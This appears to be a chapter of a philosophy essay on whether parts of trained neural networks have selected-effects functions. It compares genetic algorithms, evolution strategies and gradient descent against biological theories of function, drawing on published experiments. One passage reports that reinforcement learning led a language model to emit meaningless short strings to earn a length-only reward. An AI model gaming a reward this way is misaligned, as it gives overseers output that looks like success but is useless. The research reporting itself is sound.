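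Williams adds that the whole model's task doesn't settle what its parts are doing. A pre-trained model might work out the real capital as a step towards predicting what someone will write, or it might rely directly on which words occur together. Researchers could tell these apart by altering the model's internal activity to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its predictions more. They could test this on countries like Australia and Nigeria, which writers probably mention more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals.

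Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, go further and attribute functions to states inside the model. They ask whether a system trained only on text can have internal states that are about the world regardless of how people interpret them. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for this. A state must stand in the right causal or informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Text meets the first condition indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote it.

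To meet the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat training as selection through learning. They imagine judges who rank a model's answers only by truthfulness, and a program that makes the better answers more likely. Training then favours internal states that help the model get the facts right, so tracking those facts becomes their function. If a state with this function leads to a false answer, that is a malfunction.

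Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that pre-training alone can sometimes do the same. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The network developed internal states corresponding to the pieces on the board. When experimenters changed the state for one square from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking the board, because tracking it made the predictions more accurate. They expect this only in limited domains, since most text doesn't follow such strict rules.

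History matters as much on this view as it does for Millikan. If an untrained model's random starting parameters happened to match those of a fully trained model, the two would give identical answers, but on this view the untrained model's internal states would have no functions.

Grindrod objected in 2024 that pre-training produces most of a model's abilities, so fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether the model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is and whether its states have such functions are separate questions. Simple animals have states that are about the world, and a system without such states might still perform impressively.

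It is less certain that fine-tuning selects for truth. Raters reward answers that they judge to be true, so a false answer that they took for true would beat a true one that they took for false. By the test that separates smallness from greenness in Sober's toy, this is selection for seeming true. Where raters look up the facts, an answer seems true to them because it is true, so its truth is part of what causes the reward. The case for truth-tracking functions is therefore good on subjects where raters checked the facts and weak on those where they relied on how true an answer seemed.

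In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that states which help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that matters to success. But these training methods also include a constraint that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which can preserve a state regardless of what it does. To find out why a state lasted, an engineer could damage it before fine-tuning and run the training again. If the training repairs the state, that is evidence that it lasted because of its effect on the answers.

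## The view that functions come in degrees

On the copying, population and retention views, a thing either has a function or it doesn't, and each view is hard to apply to algorithms that only partly meet its conditions. The modern evolution strategy, for example, makes many altered copies and compares them, but none of the copies has offspring. Someone who thinks functions come in degrees doesn't have to give a yes-or-no answer in such cases. The steadying cluster could have its function fully in a bred robot and only slightly in a robot trained some other way.

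### Paradigm and marginal populations

The idea of degrees begins with populations. Godfrey-Smith ranks groups of things by how well suited they are to evolve by natural selection, and treats this as a position in a space with several dimensions. He lists five, though he calls the list "obviously incomplete":

- *Fidelity of heredity* is how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- *Abundance of variation* is how much the members differ from one another.
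- *Competition* is how far one member's success in reproducing reduces the others' chances.
- *Smoothness of the fitness landscape* is how far small changes in a trait make only small changes in success.
- *Dependence on intrinsic features* is how far differences in success come from the members' own make-up, as opposed to luck or location.

Each dimension runs from 0 to 1. When all five are high, selection can build complicated structures out of small improvements. Godfrey-Smith calls such populations *paradigm* cases. If heredity is too unreliable, a population loses improvements faster than it gains them. If the landscape is too rugged, small steps don't lead uphill. If success depends mostly on luck, the population drifts.

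Some populations clearly meet the basic conditions but have little scope for change. The cells of a worker ant vary, divide and pass on their mutations, but they are unlikely to evolve complex adaptations. *Marginal* cases meet the basic conditions only in part.

Dependence on intrinsic features is the most disputed dimension. A possum born in a good area may leave more young, and they may stay there too, but the only thing that evolves this way is where possums live. Kim Sterelny, in a 2011 symposium on Godfrey-Smith's book, replies that beavers with deeper and better protected lodges left more offspring, although living in such a lodge is not an intrinsic feature of a beaver. The dispute matters less for search algorithms, which usually test every candidate on the same task, so the main outside influence on success is luck.

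In the same symposium, Daniel Dennett proposed another dimension, running from leaving more copies to lasting longer. On that proposal, Millikan and Garson would be arguing about two ends of one scale. Godfrey-Smith considers lasting longer a weaker basis for evolution than reproducing more, and Dennett complains that Godfrey-Smith doesn't say why.

### From graded selection to graded functions

In 2020 John Matthewson used these gradations to raise a problem for the selected-effects theory:

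1. A trait has a function because selection favoured it for one of its effects.
2. Selection comes in degrees.
3. So, without a good reason to treat functions as all-or-nothing, we should expect them to come in degrees too.

Selection varies in strength, in how recent it is, and in how well the population is suited to it. Nose hairs keep particles out of the airways, but losing them does far less harm than losing the channel that carries chloride out of cells, which causes cystic fibrosis. In the standard story of the peppered moth, pale moths were harder for birds to see on clean tree trunks, dark moths were harder to see on trunks blackened by soot, and pale moths regained the advantage when the air improved. Animals scattered over a large area with plenty of food may hardly compete.

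A threshold would keep functions all-or-nothing, but Matthewson can't find a good place for one. If any selection at all is enough, there will be far too many functions. If only the most strongly selected effect counts, the white of the eye loses the function of showing others where we are looking, because its role in vision matters more. Any threshold in between, sharp or blurred, needs a biological reason, since choosing one for convenience would make functions depend on human interests. Matthewson leans towards degrees of function but isn't sure this is right.

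The view that functions come in degrees creates a serious problem for talk of malfunction. Some of our ancestors may have died because their hearts were too quiet for anyone to notice a problem. Thumping, the standard example of a mere side effect, would then be a function of the heart to a tiny degree, and a quiet heart would be malfunctioning to a tiny degree. Philosophers who define disease partly as malfunction would find a little malfunction nearly everywhere.

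Suppose one cluster in a controller steadies the robot only half the time, although steadying is fully its function, and another fails completely at something that is only slightly its function. The view that functions come in degrees gives no way to say which cluster is in worse condition. This problem is different from the familiar one of deciding when poor performance becomes malfunction.

Degrees are even harder to understand for representational content. A state inside a network can be slightly wrong about the board in a game of Othello, but it is hard to say what it would mean for the state to be slightly *about* the board. Matthewson has some grasp of what partial disease might be but finds the idea of partial content unclear.

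### Four algorithms on five dimensions

The table below uses Godfrey-Smith's definitions to score four search algorithms. The scores are not a published result. They are in words because Godfrey-Smith himself falls back on "high", "intermediate" and "low" when pressed about measurement. For gradient descent, successive states of the network stand in for parents and offspring.

| Dimension | Genetic algorithm | Keep-if-better search | Modern evolution strategy | Gradient descent |
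|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | High: children keep their parents' numbers, apart from small mutations and any mixing by crossover | High: a variant that wins passes on all its changes | Low: the next parent takes only a little from any one variant | High: each state keeps most of the one before |
| Abundance of variation | High: often hundreds of networks or more in each generation | Low: one parent and one variant | High: often dozens of variants in a round, sometimes a million | None: there is only one network |
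| Competition | High: many candidates for a few places as parents | High: two candidates for one place | Low: no variant can become a parent, though some settings make variants compete for influence | None: each state replaces the last automatically |
| Smoothness of the landscape | Set by the task | Set by the task | Higher than the task's own, because the average over many variants smooths out jumps | Fairly high: the method needs a slope that it can calculate |
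| Dependence on intrinsic features | High, though a lucky trial can promote a poor network | High if scores are repeatable; otherwise a lucky parent can keep its place | High for influence on the update; no score for offspring, since no variant has any | No score: there are no rivals to differ in success |

The evolution strategy scores low for heredity because it passes on the *differences* between variants only weakly, even though every variant closely resembles the parent. Selection needs those differences to be inherited. Suppose a round has 30 variants, the program uses z-scores, and one variant scores one standard deviation above the average. In a large network, where random perturbations are almost perpendicular to one another, that variant's perturbation has a correlation of about 1/√30, or 0.18, with the parent's next step. For a variant one standard deviation below the average,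 the correlation is about −0.18. If a genetic algorithm bred from the better variant and added a fresh mutation of the same size, the child's total change from the old parent would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the variant's change.

Smoothness depends mainly on the task, but an evolution strategy also changes the landscape it searches. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In keep-if-better search, the reward jumps abruptly from 0 to 1. An evolution strategy follows the average reward of its variants, which rises gradually as more of them reach the door. Gradient descent applied directly to this reward could not start, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

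The genetic algorithm scores high on nearly everything, so it belongs at one end of the series. The other three methods cannot be ranked in a single order. The evolution strategy has more variation than keep-if-better search but less heredity and competition. Gradient descent has no variation or competition but more heredity than the evolution strategy.

Adding up the scores would require weights. Take heredity, variation and competition, and count high as 1 and low as 0. Keep-if-better search then scores higher than the evolution strategy unless variation has more weight than heredity and competition combined. Godfrey-Smith's framework doesn't settle whether it should, and Matthewson doubts that one measure could cover such different things. Someone arguing by small steps from breeding to gradient descent therefore can't assume that the degree of function drops a little at each step.

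In a 2012 review of Godfrey-Smith's book, Cailin O'Connor pointed out that a single dimension can hide important differences. A landscape that is half flat and half rugged could have the same average smoothness as one that is moderately smooth throughout, although populations would evolve very differently on the two. More dimensions could distinguish these cases, but they would make the framework less clear, and clarity is one of its main attractions.

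A process can also achieve a lot despite a low score. The dimensions are supposed to help explain why some populations can evolve complex adaptations, yet gradient descent trains networks with billions of parameters without variants or competition. Sterelny makes a similar point about living things. Bullhorn acacias grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the trees. This partnership is highly evolved, although a tree with its ants does not reproduce as a unit and is at best a marginal member of a population.

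### A full function for any amount of selection

Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, defends the most generous threshold, which Matthewson had dismissed. She suggests that any degree of selection gives a trait a full function. Many traits have several functions, and nobody supposed they were equally important to selection. If tiny contributions to survival also create functions, biologists can ignore most of those functions, just as any causal explanation leaves out most of the causes.

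On this view, holding up glasses is still not a function of noses, because having nowhere to rest glasses did not cause people without noses to leave fewer children. In the peppered moth, both dark and pale colouring have the full function of camouflage. A dark moth's colouring can't perform that function on a pale trunk, but this doesn't make the function weaker.

Kingsbury also argues that extra functions would not harm Millikan's theory of content. In that theory, what a belief is about depends on one particular function, which is to take part in inferences that lead to the satisfaction of desires. A belief could also have many minor functions without changing what it is about.

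Keep-if-better search supports Kingsbury's threshold, since even the slightest advantage lets a variant replace its parent completely. Under her rule, weak selection is enough for a full function, but there must have been *some* selection. The rule therefore can't determine whether a variant that influences the next parent without having offspring has undergone selection. It doesn't help with gradient descent either, where the dispute is also about whether any selection takes place.

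Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, object to the theory on other grounds. They argue that it fits only simple kinds of selection, because a selected-effects function covers only the times when a trait did better than its rivals. When the environment varies, the times when it did worse matter too.

Their main example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches are aggressive and win nesting holes, while black-headed ones put more effort into raising young. Red-heads do well when they are rare, but spend too much energy fighting one another when they are common. Wild populations have about one red-head for every three black-heads. Winning nesting holes helps explain why aggression sometimes pays off, but not why the two types settle at that ratio.

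Another of their examples involves caution. Suppose good and bad years are equally common. One type of organism has a reproductive output of 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, while a cautious type has 0.71 in both. The cautious type has a lower average output, 0.71 against 0.75. But output multiplies from year to year, so over one good and one bad year the cautious type's total is about 0.504, against 0.5. The cautious type spreads because of its output over both kinds of year, so its success in either kind alone doesn't explain why it is there.

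Kingsbury replies that Christie and colleagues have changed the question. They ask why a trait has a certain frequency, whereas Millikan and Neander ask why a particular animal has it. A red-headed finch is aggressive partly because its ancestors won nesting holes by being aggressive. Garson can't give this reply, since he thinks selection explains only facts about populations, but anyone who wants to explain why a single controller has a steadying cluster can use it.

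*Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection* (Okasha, 2022) gives one answer to both questions. Even in the simplest cases, a function is only part of the explanation, since a full explanation would also include the genes and the available alternatives. For the theory to work, we must be able to infer a trait's function from its complete history, but it doesn't matter that we can't do the reverse. Okasha thinks the theory works where a population settles at a stable equilibrium, with each animal's trait a best response to what the others do. He sees a more serious problem where evolution doesn't lead to such an equilibrium.

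Shea answers in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* (2024) that a theory of content uses functions to pick out the outcomes that natural selection has stabilized. That task does not obviously require a full account of how common each trait became.

Okasha's and Shea's replies are enough to defend the theory in many of the difficult cases, and most search algorithms don't need them. An engineer who rewards robots for how far they walk, using the same floor throughout the search, provides the unchanging environment that Christie and colleagues say the theory needs. Their objection applies if the robots wrestle one another, because a useful move may stop working once most opponents can counter it. Degrees of function would not help there, because calling the move half a function wouldn't explain when it worked or why it stopped working.

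### What a low score could mean

If the steadying cluster comes from a process with low scores, the cluster might have a weak function, we might be uncertain whether it has one, or it might be a borderline case of a yes-or-no concept.

Calling a function weak makes sense if the score reflects how much the effect contributed to keeping the trait. Christie and colleagues point out that a trait can survive mainly by luck, with its useful effect only slightly improving the odds. An engineer could measure the effect's contribution by rerunning the search from the generation in which the cluster first appeared, a hundred times normally and a hundred times with the robot in a harness so that it cannot fall. If the cluster survives in 90 of the normal runs and 85 of the harnessed ones, steadying explains little of its survival, but if it survives in only 5 of the harnessed runs, steadying explains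 nearly all of it.

But scores for variation and competition don't measure this contribution. Keep-if-better search has only one variant at a time, but the program may still have kept the cluster solely because it steadied the robot. Steadying would then explain the cluster as much as it would in any genetic algorithm. So a process can be far from a paradigm case without its products' functions being weak.

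Uncertainty is common in biology, where much of the relevant history is lost. But an engineer may have a complete record of an evolution strategy, including every perturbation and reward, and still not know whether to say that its variants were selected. More data would not settle the question, so the low score does not reflect missing evidence.

In a borderline case, someone can count every hair on a man's head and still be unable to say whether he is bald. On this reading, "function" is still a yes-or-no concept, but the question of whether something has a function sometimes has no definite answer. If it is indefinite whether the cluster is for steadying, then it is also indefinite whether a damaged cluster is malfunctioning, which is easier to accept than the existence of countless tiny malfunctions.

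Matthewson's demand for a principled boundary still applies, but there is a reason the evolution strategy is a doubtful case. Reproduction matters to the theory because it lets an effect of earlier things explain the existence of later ones. The evolution strategy does part of this without reproduction, since the variants' rewards help explain the next parent.

Gradient descent has no variants at all, so if selection requires variants that differ in success, it is a clear case of no selection rather than a borderline one. This is true however smooth its landscape is and however closely each state resembles the last. For its products to have functions of their own, even to a slight degree, something else would have to play the role that differences between variants play in a population.

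## How closely selection by trial follows the gradient

The slope of the reward is the obvious candidate for that role. Gradient descent calculates the slope directly, but searches that only run variants and compare their scores also climb it, at least on average. Evolution strategies are designed to do this. Keep-if-better search does it too, although it only checks which of two scores is larger and never estimates a slope.

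### The slope of an average

Let J(θ) again be the average reward over an evolution strategy's possible variants, θ + σε, which are normally distributed around the parent θ. We want to know how J changes when θ moves a little.

Take a single parameter first. If the parent moves to the right, the cloud moves with it, so variants on the right become more common and variants on the left become rarer. For a bell curve, the frequency of the variant at θ + σε changes at a proportional rate of ε/σ. To find how the average reward changes, multiply each variant's reward by that rate and average over the cloud:

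slope of J = (1/σ) · E[R(θ + σε) ε]

Here E means the average over all possible random draws. With many parameters, the same reasoning applies to each of them separately.

This derivation doesn't require the reward itself to have a slope, so the method works with rewards that jump. The parent's own score also doesn't appear in the formula. Since ε averages to zero, adding the same amount to every variant's reward, or subtracting it, doesn't change the slope.

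The slope of J can differ from the slope of R at the parent. For the toy reward with its peak at (2, 1), averaging over the cloud lowers every score by the same amount, 2σ², so the two slopes agree whatever the width of the cloud. But suppose the reward is x³ and the parent is at 0. The slope of R there is zero, so gradient descent would not move. The average over the cloud is x³ + 3σ²x, whose slope at 0 is 3σ², so an evolution strategy would move to the right.

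A perturbation of d parameters has a length of about σ√d, so variants land further away as networks grow unless σ shrinks to compensate. Sarkar and colleagues proved that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the evolution strategy's slope converges on the ordinary gradient for a very broad class of rewards. If σ shrinks more slowly, the gap can grow without limit, even for smooth cubic rewards. The theorem describes a trend as networks grow, so it doesn't give a cutoff for any particular network.

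### Keep-if-better search also climbs the slope

Suppose that near the parent the reward is linear, like a tilted plane, and let g be its gradient. Split the random change ε into a part that points straight uphill, of size u, and a sideways part. Only the uphill part affects the score:

R(θ + σε) − R(θ) = σ|g|u

where |g| is the steepness. The number u follows a bell curve with a spread of 1, however many parameters there are. The program keeps the variant when u is positive, which happens half the time. The sideways part has no influence on that decision, so over many trials it averages to zero. If a rejected trial counts as a step of zero, the average uphill movement per trial is

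σ · ∫₀^∞ u · e^(−u²/2)/√(2π) du = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

So the average step points exactly along the gradient. Its length depends on σ but not on how steep the slope is, because only the order of the two scores counts. At (0, 0) in the toy search, with σ at 0.1, the average step leads to about (0.036, 0.018), which is in the same direction gradient descent takes.

A tilted plane is an idealization, but Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that the result holds for any smooth loss if the mutations are small enough. They considered a slightly more general search, which always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a variant that is worse. The probability of accepting a worse variant is e^(−βΔ), where Δ is the increase in the loss and β sets how strict the search is. For ordinary values of β, the average step is

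−(βσ²/2) × the gradient of the loss

This is plain gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If β is infinite, the program never accepts a worse variant, which makes this keep-if-better search. The average step then has the fixed length σ/√(2π), as on the tilted plane. In both cases each run also wanders at random, so the search amounts to gradient descent with added noise, and it works without a population.

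Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training a small network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. They ran keep-if-better search 1,000 times from the same starting network and compared the runs with gradient descent, using a matching step length. The individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and their average stayed close to it, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. They repeated the test on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs, and got essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. With larger mutations, the search could still learn but no longer followed the path of gradient descent, and with very large mutations it stopped learning.

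No network has the average history of 1,000 runs, which matters when the question is about function. In any one run, the program tried particular changes, kept some because the score didn't fall, and discarded others. An explanation of why the steadying cluster is in this controller would mention those trials, which differ from run to run. But the proof shows that with small mutations, keep-if-better search and gradient descent head for the same places, which rules out one reason for thinking they must produce different kinds of thing.

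### Ten thousand variants against an exact gradient

In 2017, in early work on large networks, Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately an evolution strategy estimated the gradient on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A program can calculate the exact gradient for this task, so they could compare it with the estimate at every step. Their network had 3,274,634 weights, and each step used 10,000 variants and a random batch of 50 images.

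The correlation between the estimated gradient and the true one averaged only 3.9% and hardly changed during training. Yet after 2,000 steps the network recognized 96.99% of the test digits, against 98.69% for a network trained with the exact gradient. A weak correlation limits learning less than its size suggests, partly because the exact gradient is itself a rough guide. When Zhang and colleagues calculated exact gradients from two different batches of images, the correlation between them averaged 39%.

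They then ran gradient descent with just enough random noise added to the exact gradient to lower its correlation with the true gradient to the evolution strategy's level. Although the evolution strategy scored 10,000 altered networks at every step and gradient descent scored none, the two learning curves were almost identical, even in their small ups and downs, which came from the batches of images that both methods shared.

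The noisy version took much less computation to run, so they used it to predict how well larger populations would do. After 40,000 steps, accuracy was 98.39% with a 4% correlation, 98.99% with a 20% correlation, and 99.11% with the exact gradient. Reaching a 20% correlation took about 274,000 variants, roughly 27 times as many as a 4% correlation took. This is consistent with the correlation growing with the square root of the number of variants.

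In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave each variant in a round its own random selection of images instead of testing them all on the same 50. A variant could score well just by drawing easy digits, but accuracy rose from 96.99% to 97.44% because the round as a whole covered far more images and the luck of individual variants largely averaged out. The change improved the estimate of the slope while making the comparison between any two variants less fair, which fits poorly with the picture of variants as rivals in a fair contest.

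### What a wide cloud finds

The discussion so far has concerned narrow clouds. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) argued in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that with wider clouds, an evolution strategy optimizes the average performance of the variants instead of the performance of a single network. The cloud with the best average may be centered somewhere other than the best single network.

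Their clearest example has two parameters and a reward that rises towards the middle but is zero inside a small central hole. With σ at 0.16, the search moved its parent to the centre of the hole. With σ at 0.04, the parent settled far enough to one side that even the edge of the cloud stayed outside the hole. With σ at 0.002, the parent stopped at the rim, as it did with ordinary finite differences.

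A simpler case shows why the parent would stay in such a bad place. Suppose the reward is 1 on a ring one unit from the centre, and 0 inside it. If the parent is at the centre and its four variants are one unit away, one on each side, every variant gets the maximum reward. Their contributions cancel, so the parent doesn't move.

This is a strange result for a theory that bases functions on past effects. The parent at the centre scores nothing, and all the successes came from variants that the program has discarded. If the parent's parts have functions, they have them because of things other networks did that these parts can't do. The theory allows a part to have a function it can't perform, since a stomach that can't digest still has the function of digesting. But most stomachs work, whereas here the search has settled on a parent that fails.

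Lehman and colleagues also tested whether the wide cloud was responding to the rewards its variants found or was simply harder to stop. In one landscape, the reward rose to the edge of a gap with no reward, then rose again on the far side. A search with σ at 0.18 crossed the gap because some of its variants had already landed beyond it. In a second landscape, there was no reward beyond the edge, and the same search stayed where it was. Finite differences with *momentum*, a common addition to gradient descent that keeps the search moving in its recent direction, crossed the gap in the first landscape but also went over the edge in the second. The wide cloud crossed only when some variants had done well on the far side, so in this case the variants' performance explains something that the slope at the parent can't.

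The difference also appeared when Lehman and colleagues trained controllers with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and a policy-gradient method. They picked ten controllers from each method that walked about equally well, made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each, and measured how much of the original's reward the typical copy kept. The evolution strategy's controllers kept significantly more than the others. The policy-gradient controllers came second, although that method never perturbs parameters.

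Suppose one of these robust controllers has a second cluster that steadies the robot when the first is damaged. The backup makes no difference in an unaltered controller, so gradient descent, which follows the slope at the parent, would not act to preserve it. In an evolution strategy, the backup would have kept many of the altered variants from falling, and it could be there for that reason. If wide-cloud evolution strategies create functions at all, they could create some that gradient descent cannot, even for the same robot and the same reward. Nobody looked inside the humanoid controllers, so it is unknown whether they contained such backups.

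Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, replied that pictures with two parameters are misleading. Some variants then land close to the parent and others far off, whereas with many parameters almost all land at about the same distance, forming something like a thin shell around the parent. For the humanoid controllers, with σ at 0.02, that distance would be about 8.2, give or take 0.014. They proved that as the number of parameters grows, an evolution strategy becomes equivalent to finite differences with perturbations of the same size.

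The proof is correct, but it does not refute most of the original claim. Lehman and colleagues had compared wide clouds with *tiny* finite differences, and Raisbeck and colleagues agree that the method follows the ordinary gradient only if σ is small. A shell can also surround a hole as well as a cloud can. Raisbeck and colleagues doubted that searching with large perturbations would ever work in practice where it did not approximate the ordinary gradient, and in 2019 they knew of no evidence that it did.

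### Thirty variants for billions of parameters

Qiu and colleagues used the method to train every parameter of language models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 variants per round. Earlier work had typically used 10,000 or more on networks a thousand times smaller. Their success is surprising if a good estimate of the gradient takes hundreds of thousands of variants for three million weights.

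Qiu and colleagues' main test was the Countdown task, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, while two standard reinforcement-learning methods raised it by 17.9 to 21.4 points. The evolution strategy raised the largest Qwen model's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the better of the two reinforcement-learning methods reached 55.1%. The researchers tuned the reinforcement-learning settings for each model but used the same evolution-strategy settings for every model, so the comparison favoured reinforcement learning if anything.

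They also rewarded a model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. The reward depended on length alone, so a model could earn it with gibberish. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the engineers added a large enough penalty for straying from the original model. The evolution strategy never did this, even without such a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such tricks tend to be fragile, meaning that models with slightly different parameters don't earn the reward, so the average over the cloud stays low. They had not tested this explanation. If it is right, an evolution strategy would be less likely to produce a part like the one that shakes the robot's distance sensor, at least where the trick depends on precise settings.

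Qiu and colleagues left open why 30 variants were enough. The result is surprising because almost every random direction in so large a space is nearly perpendicular to the useful one. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *HYPER-ES*, where they call the direct approach highly ineffective for such models.

Thirty isn't a threshold, either. Cho and Han got improvements with two directions per round and calculated when so few would fail. With a reward that counts correct answers, the two variants in an opposite pair sometimes tie, and a tie doesn't show which direction is better. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 16 problems per round, they measured ties in 19% of pairs. At that rate, both pairs would tie in about 4% of rounds, a small loss.

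Cho and Han proved a stronger result for finely graded rewards, which produce no ties. If the total number of pairs is fixed and the learning rate rises in proportion to the number of pairs in each round, then near the starting point the expected movement and its spread are the same whether the program uses many small rounds or a few large ones. They don't extend this to whole training runs. Within that limit, the result counts against the idea that a large field of competitors helps explain these searches, because comparing 30 pairs together leads to the same place, on average, as taking 30 pairs one at a time.

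### Better parents from worse variants

In November 2026, Dailey and colleagues reported runs in which parents improved even though none of their variants was better. The search's success therefore can't be fully explained by language models being so unusually easy to improve that even 30 random variants include a few good ones for the search to move towards.

They trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on two tasks, Countdown and four-by-four Sudoku. They set σ at 0.001 and tested every variant on the same 800 problems. The models always chose their most likely answer, so chance did not affect the scores. At the start of training, a good share of the variants beat the parent. Partway through, that share fell to around zero and stayed there, while the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with a model from another family and with a small image-recognition network that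 started from random weights.

Even variants that score far worse than the parent can show which direction raises the reward. Let the reward be R = −x² − y², with its peak at (0, 0). The parent is close to the peak, at (0.1, 0), and scores −0.01. Its four variants are each one unit away, one in each direction along x and y.

| Variant | Score | Score minus the average | Contribution to the weighted sum |
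|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0) | −1.21 | −0.20 | (−0.20, 0) |
| (−0.9, 0) | −0.81 | +0.20 | (−0.20, 0) |
| (0.1, 1) | −1.01 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.1, −1) | −1.01 | 0 | (0, 0) |

All four variants are far worse than the parent. The best, (−0.9, 0), overshoots the peak and lands nine times as far from it as the parent. Yet the weighted sum is (−0.40, 0), which points straight from the parent to the peak. Any move in that direction shorter than 0.2 improves on the parent, and a quarter of the sum leads exactly to (0, 0). Keep-if-better search would have rejected all four variants. A genetic algorithm that didn't keep its old parent would have replaced it with the much worse (−0.9, 0).

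In this example the variants fail because they jump too far. In a large network they can fail even when each parameter changes very little, because there are so many parameters to change. Take the same kind of reward with 10,000 parameters, put the parent at a distance of 1 from the peak, and set σ to 0.001. A variant's score is then very nearly

−1 − 0.01 + 0.002u

where u measures how far the variant leans towards the peak. The parent scores −1. Every variant loses about 0.01 because its changes are nearly all sideways, and sideways movement on a rounded hill leads down. To beat the parent, a variant would need a u greater than 5, and the chance of that is about one in 3.5 million. But since all the variants lose practically the same amount, the loss disappears when the program subtracts the average score. What remains is 0.002u, which ranks the variants by how far they lean towards the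 peak. With 30 variants, z-scores and a learning rate of 0.003, the parent gains about 0.003 per round, although every variant is about 0.01 worse than it is.

Dailey and colleagues' explanation has the same structure, and they tested each part of it on saved copies of the model. First, they randomly altered copies from different stages of training, 300 times at each of several sizes of change. In the untrained model, larger changes made the scores more varied but not lower on average. After 100 rounds, larger changes clearly lowered the scores, which means that the score now curved downward around the model. After 500 rounds the effect was stronger.

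Second, they checked whether the ranking of bad variants was informative by comparing the scores of the same 300 directions at small and large step sizes. Directions that did relatively well at one size usually did relatively well at the other, even where every large change had made the model worse. So a direction that does the least harm at full size tends to be a good one for a much smaller step.

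Third, they explained why the full update had worked better than following only the best of the 30. The best variant moves partly towards the peak, but it also moves a long way sideways. Adding up all 30 keeps the movement they share, while the sideways movements partly cancel. The cancelling matters only until the sideways movement no longer lowers the reward much. In the Sudoku runs, the gain per round levelled off at about 30 variants, which answers the question that Qiu and colleagues had left open.

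It would seem sensible to use smaller perturbations, so that some variants do beat the parent. Dailey and colleagues tried this, with σ at a quarter and at a tenth of its usual value. More variants beat their parent, and the model made much less progress. The reward has many tiny bumps, and over short distances the bumps hide the general slope. Longer distances make the slope easier to detect, but past a certain point the curvature of the hill confuses the comparison. In their mathematical model of the search, the best compromise is

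σ⁴ = 2s² / C

where s is the typical size of the bumps and C is the sum of the squared curvatures in all directions. At that value of σ, unless the hill curves in only a handful of directions, the typical variant scores well below the parent compared with the spread among the variants. A search with well-chosen settings should therefore be expected to produce worse variants.

The variants could still have been selected even though they were worse than the parent, because natural selection compares members of a generation with one another. In a drought, every young finch may do worse than its parents did, and selection can still favour deep beaks over shallow ones. Similarly, if variants with a stronger steadying cluster fell over less often than variants with a weaker one, the stronger cluster made a difference in the usual way, even if all the variants fell over more often than the parent.

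But the finches with deep beaks survive the drought and have young, while the evolution strategy keeps none of the variants that did well. A genetic algorithm needs to produce better individuals to make progress, because those are the ones it keeps. In the evolution strategy's test with smaller perturbations, however, the setting that produced more successful variants produced the poorer model. The variants were useful because their results indicated which direction to move the model, and even variants that did badly could provide this information.

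### One equation for a lineage and a marble

The results are fairly conclusive about how these searches behave. When the perturbations are small, keep-if-better search and evolution strategies on average move as gradient descent does, with random wandering added. When the perturbations are large, an evolution strategy instead climbs the slope of an averaged reward and can end up somewhere that gradient descent would not. An evolution strategy doesn't need successful variants in either case. So nobody can defend a sharp line between selection and gradient descent by saying that only one of them could have built a particular controller.

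Selected-effects functions depend on history, so the controllers' parts may still have different functions. Zhang and colleagues' two programs had the same learning curve, but one ran 10,000 variants at every step and the other ran none. The learning curves don't show whether this difference matters. People who think function requires trials will say it does, while those who think retention for an effect is enough will say that in both programs the weights changed as they did because of their effect on the errors.

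Whitelam and colleagues' proof gives another reason not to infer functions from the mathematics. When the search sometimes accepts a worse variant, its path follows an equation that physicists already used for a particle drifting downhill through a thick liquid under random jolts. The same equation describes the marble creeping down the oiled bowl on the trembling table, and the marble is not *for* being at the bottom. If following the same equation were enough for having the same functions, either the marble would have a function or the parts of a controller selected trial by trial would have none.

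## Whether a computed gradient can replace variants that were tried

Neighbouring algorithms in the series often build nearly the same controller, which makes it tempting to extend functions from bred controllers to trained ones by small steps:

1. When a genetic algorithm breeds a controller, the parts that helped its ancestors win their places have selected-effects functions.
2. Each algorithm in the series from genetic algorithms to gradient descent differs only a little from the next.
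3. A small difference between two algorithms can't deprive their products of functions.
4. So the parts of a controller trained by gradient descent have functions too.

### Filling in the gaps

Few people in this debate need to deny that bred controllers have functions. These controllers are copied and compete, and their past effects explain what is there now. Someone who denied them functions would have to add a further condition, such as being alive, and justify it.

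Whether the steps are small depends on how we measure them. Adding up all the variants instead of promoting the best one changes only a line or two of code, but after that change no controller descends from any one variant. A small change in the code can therefore be an important change in how controllers are produced.

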